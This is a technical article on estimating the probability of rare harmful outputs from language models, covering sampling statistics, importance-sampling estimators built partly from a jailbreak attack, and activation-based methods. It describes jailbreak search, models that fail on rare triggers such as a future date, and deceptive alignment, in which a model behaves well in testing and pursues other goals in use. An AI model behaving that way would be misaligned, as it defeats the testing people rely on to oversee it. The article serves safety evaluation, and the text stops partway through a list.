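# Estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models: sampling and adversarial search

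## What a rare-output probability is, and how far counting gets

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, and it then answers questions, writes code or holds a conversation by producing a likely continuation of the text it receives. A few of its continuations are unacceptable, and some of those are so rare that a tester can run the model thousands of times without seeing one. Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how often such an output occurs when its probability is too small to measure by running the model and counting. Researchers have worked on it mostly with small models, because they can still run these enough times to get a direct count, which they use to check methods that need less computation.

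### Tokens, logits and completions

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short pieces, often words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the estimation problem for language models and worked with small ones with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A token whose logit is 5 higher than another's is therefore e⁵, or about 148, times as probable.

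The program then picks the next token by argmax decoding or by sampling. Argmax decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the top one. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, so temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, the ratio of 148 grows to about 22,000. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people write "temperature 0" for argmax decoding. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure until it reaches a length limit or an end marker. The text generated after the prompt is called the completion.

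The probability of one exact completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and it is nearly always tiny. A completion of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, appears about three times in 100,000 samples. We therefore estimate the probability of a property that many different completions share, such as containing instructions for a crime. Listing all those completions and adding up their probabilities is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens already allows about 7 × 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens.

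### What the probability is a probability of

Wu and Hilton's definition starts from a model M, a distribution D from which inputs x come, and a test C that answers yes or no for any output. The quantity to estimate is

p = Pr[ C(M(x)) = 1 ], with x drawn from D.

The property that C checks is the target event, and D is the input distribution. Changing either one changes p, so a statement like "the model does this once in a million runs" is meaningless without a specified input distribution.

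In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the target event is that one chosen token has the highest logit after the prompt. The Alignment Research Center, where they did the work, calls this unrealistic in its own account, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, because a filter could block an unwanted token. The definition also covers more complex events. For example, "the model writes buggy code" qualifies if a second model reads the code and answers a question about bugs, and a program checks whether that answer ends in YES.

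The literature studies two different sources of randomness, and it matters a good deal which one a given number describes.

One source of randomness is the input. Wu and Hilton use argmax decoding, so only the prompt is random, and a given prompt either always produces the target token or never does. In one of their input distributions, each prompt is a string of tokens drawn at random with the frequencies they have in Python code, and it always ends in a colon. The probability of the target token is the share of prompts that produce it, weighted by how likely each prompt is. Wu and Hilton picked target tokens for which this probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same setting and range.

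The other source of randomness is decoding. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) holds one prompt fixed and lets the sampled completion vary. One of its prompts asks how to make a convincing fake ID or passport. Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, refused in one sample. In another, it offered "general steps" under a disclaimer, and an automatic judge rated that answer harmful. The probability here is the share of completions to this one prompt in which the target event occurs.

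Suppose that each approach reports 10⁻⁶. With a random input and argmax decoding, one prompt in a million fails, and it fails for everybody who sends it. With a fixed prompt and random decoding, anyone who sends that prompt repeatedly can expect a failure about once in a million attempts, and the figure applies only to that prompt. The first number averages over prompts and the second over random decoding, so neither can be converted into the other. A fixed prompt under argmax decoding has a probability of exactly 0 or exactly 1, so a model could score 0 on every prompt in Wu and Hilton's sense and still have a small chance of failing on each of them at temperature 1. Averaging the fixed-prompt probability over an input distribution combines the two approaches, but it requires measurements for many prompts, and the average doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in a few prompts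 or spread thinly over all of them.

Even for a single prompt, the probability of a rare output depends on the sampling settings. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also study fixed prompts in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They sampled completions of one prompt from one model at two temperatures and found no harmful completions at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### Why such small numbers matter

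Rare outputs matter partly because a model in use may run far more often than it ever did in training or testing. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which produce one such output a day on average. For some uses, such as the autonomous vehicles and medical infrastructure that Parulekar and Liu name, a single failure is too many. Rare inputs can also become common. Users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training, and once a jailbreak circulates, an input that random testing would almost never have produced becomes an ordinary one. This can also happen without an attacker. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Prompts that look like 2032 are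 scarce in today's test sets, but the model will receive only such prompts in 2032.

### Does a case exist, or how often does it occur?

Most safety testing looks for failures directly. Adversarial search optimises for inputs that make a model produce the target event. In red-teaming, its practical form, people or programs attack the model and record what works. One success is enough to show that such an input exists. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the laboratory of a security company, expresses this in terms of odds. If a procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced harmful output multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 1/ε. When the output is rare, failing to find one barely changes those odds, however many prompts the tester tried.

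Finding one trigger gives a tester very little information about how often the rare output occurs. Suppose a search over prompts of 30 random tokens finds one trigger, and each token in it has a probability of one in a thousand. That exact prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ under the input distribution, so the tester knows only that p is at least 10⁻⁹⁰. The true value could be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁶⁰, depending on how many other triggers exist and how likely they are. The goal of estimation is to find the total probability of all the triggers. Estimation can use what a search finds, through a reweighting technique called importance sampling, but it doesn't have to. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes methods that do not rely on evaluating the model on concrete inputs.

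### Counting runs

The obvious method is to draw n runs from the real distribution and report the share in which the target event occurs. This is naive sampling, or plain Monte Carlo. It needs no access to the inside of the model and no theory of why the event happens, and on average its answer is right. If the runs are independent, the number of hits X follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). The estimate X/n then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare event the useful figure is this error as a fraction of p itself:

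relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives the number of runs needed to estimate a probability p with relative error δ as about 1/(pδ²). For p = 10⁻⁶ and an error of 10%, that is 10⁸ runs. Engineers have long used the same rule to estimate the chance that a structure fails. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012)
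states that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with 10% error takes about 10ʳ⁺² simulations. Since the expected number of hits in n runs is np, the relative error depends on the number of hits. A hundred hits give an error of about 10%, and four give about 50%, however rare the event is, but a rarer event takes more runs to produce them.

Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model. We can use simple binomial arithmetic to calculate how well naive sampling performs with that many runs.

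| True probability | Expected hits in 65,536 runs | Chance of no hit at all | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 66 | practically 0 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 | 0.14% | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.66 | 52% | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 | 94% | 10⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.00007 | 99.99% | 10¹¹ |

They chose the budget so that counting would almost never return a positive estimate in their range. This holds for most of the range, but at its upper edge, 10⁻⁵, nearly half of all estimation attempts produce a hit. A single hit gives an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so the result there is either zero or at least 1.5 times the true probability.

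Wu and Hilton also used naive sampling to obtain reference probabilities for checking other methods, with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) runs for each model and input distribution. This many runs is feasible only because the models are so small. A token with probability 10⁻⁵ is expected to appear about 43,000 times, which gives its reference value a relative error of about 0.5%. At 10⁻⁹, the expected count is 4.3 and the relative error is 48%, so the rarest reference values are rough estimates.

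An estimate of a rare-output probability p needs a small error relative to p, because the goal is to learn how small p is. If p is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of one in a million, which would be excellent in most of statistics, but its relative error is 100%. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues for using relative error for this reason, and counts an estimate of zero as a substantial error. Wu and Hilton observe that an estimate of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

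### What no hits allow one to claim

A count of zero still sets an upper limit on the probability. If the true probability is p, the chance of a zero count in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Any larger p would give a zero count less than 5% of the time. Medical statisticians call this shortcut the "rule of three" and use it for drug trials in which no patient suffers a side effect.

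If the event never occurs in 65,536 runs, the upper limit on its probability is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability could still be 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁹ or zero. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁶ takes about three million runs without the event. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁶ would take far more, 10⁸ runs, so an upper limit may be enough for some decisions.

Kaur asks how much a test with no failures should change our opinion of a model, using a test of 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that fails on 0.05%, so passing is hardly evidence for the lower rate. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so the same result is strong evidence for the lower rate, and 138 prompts without a failure would be enough to halve the odds of the higher one. When the higher rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and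 the lower rate is half of it, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve those odds.

Kaur also concludes, more surprisingly, that above a failure rate of about 0.13%, seeing no failures in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than seeing one. The algebra is right, but above about 0.27%, as Kaur notes, even one failure favors the safer model, because the worse model would be expected to fail more often. So over most of the range above 0.13%, both results favor the safer model.

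All of this assumes independent runs. A test set with twenty rewordings of each question has fewer independent trials than prompts, so the limit 3/n is too low if n is the number of prompts.

### Intervals for a handful of hits

Testers of rare outputs most often get between zero and a hundred hits. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem and fails in this range. With no hits it shrinks to a single point at zero, and with one hit its lower end is negative.

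Two replacements are standard. The Wilson interval, with p̂ for the observed share and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, runs between

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

The exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, and Nazeri and colleagues use it for language models. Its lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of x or more hits is 2.5%, and its upper limit is the value at which the probability of x or fewer hits is 2.5%. With no hits, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is a little above the rule of three because the exact interval allows a 2.5% error at the upper end rather than the full 5%.

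For 10,000 runs the three methods give the following 95% intervals, in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Hits | Textbook interval | Wilson | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.2 to 5.7 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 7.9 | 1.6 to 10.3 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 10 | 3.8 to 16.2 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is somewhat wider than Wilson's, whose coverage is only approximately 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a simulation of 80,000 small evaluations with 3 to 100 questions each. At the small sizes, only Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage. The paper's full title advises against the textbook interval below a few hundred data points, but for rare events the interval can be unreliable even with many more. The accuracy of its approximation depends on the number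 of hits, so it is as poor with one hit in 10,000 runs as with one in 100.

Either interval jumps when a new hit arrives. Nazeri and colleagues plot this for the prompt that gave four harmful completions at temperature 1.0. The limits fall gradually as clean samples accumulate, then rise sharply with each hit. Nazeri and colleagues also show that a modest number of generated tokens leaves the upper limit high when the target event concerns a whole completion. In one of their tests, on the model Phi-4, 1,000 generated tokens yielded no hits and an upper limit of 26%, about what a dozen completions without a hit would give.

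### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell and colleagues ran the most extensive count of this kind on models of practical size. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing whether models refuse, without using jailbreaks. Each model answered every request once with greedy (argmax) decoding and 10,000 times with sampling at temperature 1.0. The benchmark's judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

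| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On greedy answers, Olmo-3-7B failed on one request out of 313 and Llama-3.1-8B failed on five. A tester who saw only the greedy results would call both models safe on nearly all of these requests, and could not tell Llama-3.1-8B from Qwen2.5-7B. After 10,000 answers, the latter two models are ten points apart. Some other safety evaluations draw a few hundred samples per prompt, but 300 samples would still miss a completion with a probability of 10⁻⁴ 97% of the time.

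The 74.0% is easy to misread. It is a share of requests, and it does not mean that Llama-3.1-8B answers harmfully 74% of the time or anything near it. A request enters the second column with one harmful answer in 10,000 or with 9,000. Where there was exactly one, the exact interval for that request's probability runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of more than 200. Where there was none, the probability could still be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴. At ten hits the interval is tolerable, 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (A footnote in the paper prints that upper limit as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which would put it below the estimate.)

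The columns also differ in both the number of answers and the decoding method. A single answer at temperature 1.0 would have been a cleaner baseline, and it might well have failed on a somewhat different set of requests. But decoding seems unlikely to explain much of the gap when one column uses 10,000 times as many answers as the other.

Errors by the judge are a more serious worry. Over 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit on 63% of requests, which is about the share that had a hit with Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Their results are somewhat reassuring, since the share for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9%. If false hits were spread evenly across requests, the judge's error rate on that model's answers could not be much above 2 × 10⁻⁵. But refusals are worded differently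 from one model to another, and a judge that is accurate on Olmo's answers may be less accurate on Llama's, which often give a disclaimer and then answer in general terms. The rise from 1.6% to 74.0% is therefore good evidence that many requests that appear to be refused can still get harmful completions, but weaker evidence about any one request with only a single hit.

The count took 3.13 million completions per model. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁴ to within 10% on each of the 313 requests would take 313 million.

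## Turning a search for triggering inputs into a probability

An adversarial search concentrates on inputs that are likely to trigger the target event, so it finds examples much faster than naive sampling. But its inputs no longer follow the input distribution, so the fraction that trigger the event depends on the search as well as the model. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each success. Wu and Hilton built two estimators this way, one adapted from a jailbreak attack.

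### Why a success rate is not a probability

A toy model reads two tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. The input distribution makes all pairs equally likely, and the target event occurs only if both tokens are A. One pair in a million triggers it, so p = 10⁻⁶.

Now suppose that four testers attack this model. The first suspects that A matters and picks it a tenth of the time in each position, which succeeds in 1% of attempts. The second picks A half the time and succeeds in 25%. The third has worked out the trigger and succeeds every time. The fourth tries only other tokens and reports 0%. The model and p are the same in all four cases.

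To convert a success rate into p, a tester needs to know how much more often the search tries each input than the input distribution produces it. The second tester tries the pair AA in a quarter of attempts, which is 250,000 times its natural frequency. Dividing the 25% success rate by 250,000 gives 10⁻⁶, the correct value of p.

### The importance sampling identity

The same correction works when there are many triggers and the search favors some more than others. Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution, and let I(x) be 1 if the target event occurs on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then p is the total probability of the triggering inputs:

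p = Σ D(x) · I(x), summed over all inputs x.

Now take any other distribution Q over inputs, which is the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · I(x).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from Q. The ratio w(x) = D(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight. A tester can therefore draw n inputs from Q, run the model on each, and report

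p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xⱼ) · I(xⱼ), summed over the n samples.

Samples that don't trigger the event add nothing to the sum, but they still count towards n.

The division requires Q(x) to be above zero for every triggering input that the input distribution can produce. Under a similar condition, *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that importance sampling estimates are unbiased, meaning that they average to the true value over many repetitions. If Q excludes some triggers, the average is too low by their total probability.

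In the toy example, let Q be the second tester's distribution, which draws A half the time in each position and otherwise picks evenly among the other 999 tokens. The pair AA has probability 1/4 under Q and 10⁻⁶ under D, so each hit has weight 4 × 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 samples, the tester expects 250 hits with a standard deviation of about 13.7. With 250 hits, the estimate is 250/1,000 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 5.5%. Naive sampling needs about 3 × 10⁸ samples to reach that accuracy.

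Importance sampling has turned the problem of counting a one-in-a-million event into the problem of counting a one-in-four event. With several triggers, the saving also depends on how much the weights vary. If h is the share of samples that hit, and c is the standard deviation of the weights among hits divided by their mean, then

relative standard error = √( [ (1 + c²)/h − 1 ] / n ).

When all the hits have the same weight, c is 0 and the formula is the one for naive sampling with h in place of p. Uneven weights can cancel most of the benefit of a higher hit rate. A proposal distribution that hits half the time with c = 10 is only as accurate as one that hits once in 202 samples with equal weights.

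The best proposal distribution is D restricted to the triggering inputs, Q*(x) = D(x) · I(x)/p. Every sample from it is a hit with weight p, so a single sample gives the answer with no error. Constructing it requires already knowing p, but it shows what to aim for. For rare completions, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, seek a proposal that raises the probability of every way the event can happen by similar factors. If the toy event also occurred on the pair BB, the second tester's distribution would almost never draw BB, and the estimate would usually be half the true value, a problem called under-coverage.

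### ITGIS: tilting each position separately

Wu and Hilton's first estimator, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), applies to input distributions with independent tokens, where D(x) is a product of one probability per position. It keeps the positions independent but raises the probabilities of tokens that seem to increase the target token's logit.

The method needs a score for every possible token in every position. Trying each one would take far too many runs of the model, so ITGIS uses gradients to approximate the scores. A token enters the model as a list of 48,262 numbers, one for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. If we treat these numbers as continuous, a single backward pass calculates how quickly the target logit would change with each of them. The difference between two tokens' gradients estimates how much the logit would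 change if one replaced the other. This estimate is linear, and replacing a whole token is a large change, so it can be quite wrong on any one input. ITGIS averages the gradients over many inputs.

Let sᵢ(v) be the average gradient for token v in position i, with inputs drawn from Q. The new probability of v in that position is

Qᵢ(v) = Dᵢ(v) · exp( sᵢ(v)/T ) / Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this exponential form a Boltzmann distribution. T is again called a temperature, but it controls how strongly the search favors high-scoring inputs and has nothing to do with how the model picks its next token. Suppose that a token has probability 0.1% under D and a score 5 above all the others. At T = 5 its new probability is 0.27%, at T = 1 it is 13%, and at T = 0.5 it is 96%. A very high T gives naive sampling,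 and a very low T gives almost the same input every time. The second tester's distribution also has this form, with a score for A that is 6.9T above the rest.

The definition is circular, because the scores are averages over Q and Q depends on the scores. ITGIS gets around this by working in batches:

1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current Q.
2. Run the model on them, record the hits, and calculate an importance sampling estimate with the current Q in the weights.
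3. Use the gradients from this batch to update the scores.
4. Recalculate Q from the new scores and draw the next batch.

The final estimate is the average of the batch estimates. Each batch estimate is unbiased because the method fixes Q before drawing the batch, so changing Q between batches does not bias the average. The weights can be computed exactly because D(x) and Q(x) are both products of known numbers.

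ITGIS is limited because it treats positions separately. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. A token in the last position helps only if the token before it matches, so no token is a good choice on its own. With 1,000 equally likely tokens, the average scores are all equal, and Q stays the same as D. If chance differences between batches push both positions towards one token, say A, the search finds AA repeatedly and rarely finds the other 999 matching pairs. No distribution with independent positions can favor all the matching pairs at once.

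For some events, ITGIS may also fail to find a good proposal distribution that is available to it, because it needs part of the trigger to have part of the effect. In the toy model, drawing A more often in both positions works very well. But suppose the target logit rises by 14T when both tokens are A and doesn't rise at all for a single A. In the first batch, an A in one position has an A beside it only once in a thousand times, so its average score is 0.014T, and the update raises its probability from 0.1000% to only 0.1014%.

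### MHIS: a random walk through whole inputs

The second estimator, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), scores whole inputs. With L(x) for the target token's logit on input x, its proposal distribution is

Q(x) = D(x) · exp( L(x)/T ) / Z.

This can represent any interaction between tokens that affects the target logit. In the matching example, suppose a match raises the logit by 6.9T. Relative to non-matching pairs, each matching pair is then 999 times as likely under Q as under D. Matches make up half of the samples, and all 1,000 matching pairs are equally represented.

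The difficulty is how to draw from Q. Here Z is a sum over every possible input, and with a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens it has far too many terms to calculate. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics and physics, can draw samples from a distribution without knowing its normalising constant. It takes a random walk from one input to another. Let φ(x′|x) be the probability that the algorithm suggests x′ as the next input when the current one is x. (Statisticians call φ a proposal distribution too, but it is a rule for single steps, so "step rule" is clearer here.) Each step goes as follows:

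1. Draw a candidate x′ from φ(x′|x).
2. Calculate the acceptance probability r = min( 1, Q(x′)φ(x|x′) / [ Q(x)φ(x′|x) ] ).
3. Move to x′ with probability r. Otherwise stay at x and count it again.

Z appears in both Q(x′) and Q(x), so it cancels. If the step rule is symmetric and the two inputs are equally likely under D, the walk always accepts a candidate with a higher target logit. It accepts one whose logit is lower by 2T with probability e⁻², or about 14%. An optimiser would reject every such step and stop at the first peak, but the walk can go downhill and reach other peaks.

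To see why the walk samples from Q, imagine many walkers already distributed according to Q. The share that moves from x to x′ in one step is Q(x) · φ(x′|x) · r, which equals the smaller of Q(x)φ(x′|x) and Q(x′)φ(x|x′). Swapping x and x′ gives the same number, so equally many walkers move in each direction and the distribution remains Q. Wherever a walk starts, its distribution approaches Q over time, provided that it can reach every input. MHIS discards the first part of the walk, called the burn-in, because it still depends on the starting point.

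Wu and Hilton adapted the step rule in MHIS from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a jailbreak attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. That attack uses gradients to choose promising token substitutions and keeps the ones that work best. MHIS picks a random position, calculates the gradient of the target logit there, and draws a replacement token from a Boltzmann distribution based on that gradient. The acceptance step corrects for the bias towards promising tokens. This correction also requires the gradient at the candidate input, so each step takes more compute than a forward pass alone.

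The step rule can greatly change how many separate visits the walk makes to triggering inputs. In the matching example, Q puts half its probability on matching pairs. If the step rule picks replacement tokens uniformly, almost every candidate at a matching pair breaks the match, and the walk accepts such a candidate only once in 999 times. It therefore stays for about 1,000 steps, then takes about 1,000 more to find another match. In 65,536 steps, it visits matching pairs only about 33 times, so most of the tens of thousands of hits it records are repeats. If instead the gradient predicts the effect of each substitution exactly and the step rule uses the same T, each step has about an even chance of making or breaking a match, and the walk makes about 16,000 separate visits. Gradients of a real model are less accurate, so MHIS should fall somewhere between these two cases. It can still get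 stuck when moving from one group of triggers to another requires changing several tokens and each change on its own lowers the logit.

Turning the walk into an estimate requires the weights, and by the definition of Q these are

w(x) = D(x)/Q(x) = Z · exp( −L(x)/T ).

The last line of the pseudocode in Wu and Hilton's appendix has the inverse of this weight, but the version here follows from their formulas. Z cancels in the acceptance step but not in the weights, so MHIS has to estimate it. In the matching example, Z is 0.999 + 0.001 × 999, or about 2. Each hit has weight 2/999, or about 0.002, and half the samples are hits, which gives the correct probability of 0.001. A 30% error in Z would change the estimate by 30%, no matter how many hits the walk found.

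The two natural ways to estimate Z both have trouble with rare events. The first is to average exp(L(x)/T) over ordinary inputs, but the largest terms come from inputs with very high logits, which ordinary sampling seldom draws. The second relies on the fact that the weights must average 1 under Q, so 1/Z is the average of exp(−L(x)/T) along the walk. This average is dominated by inputs with low logits, which the walk seldom visits. Using the second estimate amounts to dividing by the sum of the weights, which is called self-normalisation. Self-normalised estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true value as the number of samples grows, but they are not exactly unbiased for a finite number. MHIS therefore has a more flexible proposal distribution than ITGIS but lacks its exact weights.

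ITGIS and MHIS both favor inputs that give the target token a high logit, but the target event requires that logit to be the highest. An input can therefore score well even if another token's logit is higher and the event doesn't occur. Parulekar and Liu instead score the difference between the target token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens, in a method that works on the model's internal values.

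### Spending less on each step

Much of the compute in MHIS goes into candidates that the walk then rejects. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Delayed-Acceptance Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (DA-MHIS). Delayed acceptance is an established variant of Metropolis–Hastings that tests candidates in two stages. The first stage rejects most of the poor candidates using an approximation to Q that is quick to compute. The second stage tests the remaining candidates with the exact Q and adjusts the acceptance probability to cancel the approximation's errors, so the walk still converges to Q.

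Suppose that the approximate test takes a twentieth of the compute of a full evaluation and rejects 80% of candidates. Each candidate then takes an average of 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25 full evaluations, a fourfold saving. The net gain is smaller because the approximation also rejects some candidates that the exact test would have accepted, so the walk moves a little less often. Yang and colleagues credit the paper with better computational efficiency in Wu and Hilton's setting. Delayed acceptance helps the walk reach triggers far from the ones it has found only by allowing more steps with the same compute.

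### Which red-teaming methods can become estimators

Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method can be turned into an importance sampling method if the importance weights can be computed. To compute the weight for an input that the search tries, the tester must know how likely the input distribution was to produce that input and how likely the search was to try it.

Most red-teaming fails the second requirement because nobody knows the probability that a human tester would type a given prompt. Greedy Coordinate Gradient is automated, but many different sequences of substitutions can lead to the same final prompt, so computing that prompt's probability requires summing over all of them. MHIS avoids this sum because its Metropolis–Hastings walk converges to a specified distribution, so the path that led to an input doesn't matter.

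Attacks in which a second language model writes the prompts are more promising. The attacker model gives a probability for each token it writes, and the product of these is the probability of the prompt. The attacker can learn from earlier attempts, as ITGIS does from earlier batches, if the tester calculates each prompt's probability given everything the attacker had seen by then. The tester must also fix the number of attempts in advance and count the failures, since stopping at the first success would bias the estimate upwards. Many sampling programs never pick tokens below some probability cutoff, which gives some prompts a probability of exactly zero, and the estimate then leaves out any triggers among them.

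The first requirement, knowing the exact probability of each input, can be just as hard to meet. Parulekar and Liu list it among the drawbacks of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton's input distributions meet it because their tokens are independent. ITGIS requires this independence, which also makes MHIS easier to implement. Tokens in real prompts are not independent, and nobody knows the exact probability that a user will send a particular prompt. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the input distribution as the output of another generative model. This makes D(x) computable, but the estimate then applies to that model's prompts, which may differ from those users write.

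Long prompts create a further problem because a prompt's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the attacker makes each of 100 tokens 1.1 times as likely as the input distribution does, the whole prompt becomes about 14,000 times as likely. Small differences in these ratios between prompts therefore produce very uneven weights, and a few samples can dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues describe the same effect for long completions.

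### Training the model to lower the estimate

The usual way to make bad outputs less likely is adversarial training, in which the developer finds inputs on which the model behaves badly and trains it to behave well on them. Wu and Hilton present low probability estimation as an alternative, since the developer could train the model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output.

With importance sampling, training a model to minimize the estimated probability is nearly the same as adversarial training. I(x) is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient, and the developer has to replace it with a smooth quantity f(x), such as the softmax probability of the target token. The training objective is then the average of w(xⱼ) · f(xⱼ) over inputs drawn from Q. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of f on those inputs, and the inputs where the search succeeded contribute most. Each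 training step therefore makes the bad output less likely on the triggers that the search found. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that the weights emphasize triggers that are likely under the input distribution.

These weights are useful when there are many triggers and limited time for training. But the search still has to find a trigger before training can remove it. Suppose a model fails on both AA and BB, but in practice the search draws only AA. Training removes the failure on AA and the estimate falls to zero, while the true probability has only halved. Searching again after training helps if the new search covers different inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, does not correspond to any red-teaming method. Training against such an estimate might therefore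 reduce failures that nobody has found an example of.

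## Estimating without finding an example

Importance sampling returns an estimate of zero unless the search finds at least one trigger. For some events, no practical search would find one. Wu and Hilton discuss one such case, a model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of its input equals a particular value. The Alignment Research Center hopes that low probability estimation can help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and testing but would pursue other goals once in use. Testers may never see an example of such a model pursuing those goals. Hilton argues that methods that examine the inside of a model are more promising for this problem than methods that use only its inputs and outputs.

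Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of an event that no sampled input has triggered. It uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes between its input and its logits. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, a set of slides on Wu and Hilton's work, describes two steps. The first fits an idealized distribution to some of the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The second calculates how likely the event would be if the activations followed that distribution. The second step can take much less computation than running the model, especially if there is a formula for the answer.

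### Fitting a normal curve to the logit gap

The simplest method is Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), which Wu and Hilton treat as a baseline. GLD records the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit on each sampled input. The target event occurs when this gap closes. GLD assumes that the gap is normally distributed, estimates its mean and standard deviation from the sample, and calculates the probability that the gap closes.

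Suppose the target token's logit is on average 12 below the top one, with a standard deviation of 2. To close the gap, the difference must be 6 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ under a normal distribution. The highest of 65,536 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. GLD therefore has no direct data between 4.2 and 6 standard deviations and relies entirely on the assumed shape there. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the standard deviation is 2.2 instead of 2, the probability rises to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, 25 times as high.

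### Quadratic Logit Decomposition, step by step

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each sampled activation into two parts and assumes the parts are independent, so any first part could have occurred with any second part. It doesn't assume a particular curve.

QLD works on the activation at the last token position, just before the unembedding, which is the matrix that converts an activation into logits. In Wu and Hilton's models this activation is a list of 512 numbers, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. The method has five steps:

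1. Run the model on n inputs from the input distribution and record the n activations.
2. Whiten the activations. This means subtracting their mean and applying a linear transformation that gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and makes all pairs of coordinates uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest accepting vector, which is the point closest to the origin at which the target token has the highest logit. Its direction is d.
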